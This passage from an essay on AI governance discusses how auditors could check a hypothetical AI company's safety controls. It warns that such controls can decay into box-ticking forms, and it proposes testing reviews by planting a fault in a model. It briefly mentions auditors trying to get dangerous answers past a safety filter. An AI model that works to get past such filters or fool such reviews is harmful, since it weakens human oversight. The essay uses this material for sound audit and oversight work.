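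An audit of Larch could combine both kinds of work, as an integrated audit does. The auditor could check whether Larch installed its filter on every product and then try to get dangerous answers past the filter.

### Controls built for the auditor

The most serious objection to extending control audits is Cunningham's complaint that companies design controls to be easy to audit. In a 2004 article attached to his 2025 testimony, he cited a university's proposal that academics with research grants fill in time sheets. An auditor could confirm that everyone had done so but would learn nothing about the value of the research. He also warned that the limits of auditing "multiply" when auditors move beyond financial controls, with which they have the most experience.

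This could easily happen at Larch. After an adverse opinion, Larch might replace a two-week review with a one-page form and program its software to refuse access until someone completes the form. The next auditor would find that all 40 reviews were done on time, even though they had become worthless.

A mock checklist from Homewood and colleagues has a similar weakness. It is meant to keep a *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after release. Its five yes-or-no items include whether two people are responsible for monitoring the safety case and whether staff meet to discuss it after each release. A company could pass all five even if its safety case was wrong.

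Cunningham gives little data on how often companies design controls this way, and he wants lighter regulation. But Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, also warn that audits can turn into box-ticking. The danger is probably greater for AI than for accounting. Financial auditors also test the figures, and a wrong number may lead them to a useless control. A useless safety review could go unnoticed until a model caused harm.

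The auditor could reduce this danger by testing the review itself. She could ask how often the reviewers had delayed or refused a move, and look more closely if they had approved all 40 without changes. With the board's permission, she could also plant a fault in a model, submit it in a secure environment, and see whether the reviewers found it. If they missed it, she should conclude that the control is ineffective, even if every form was complete and on time.
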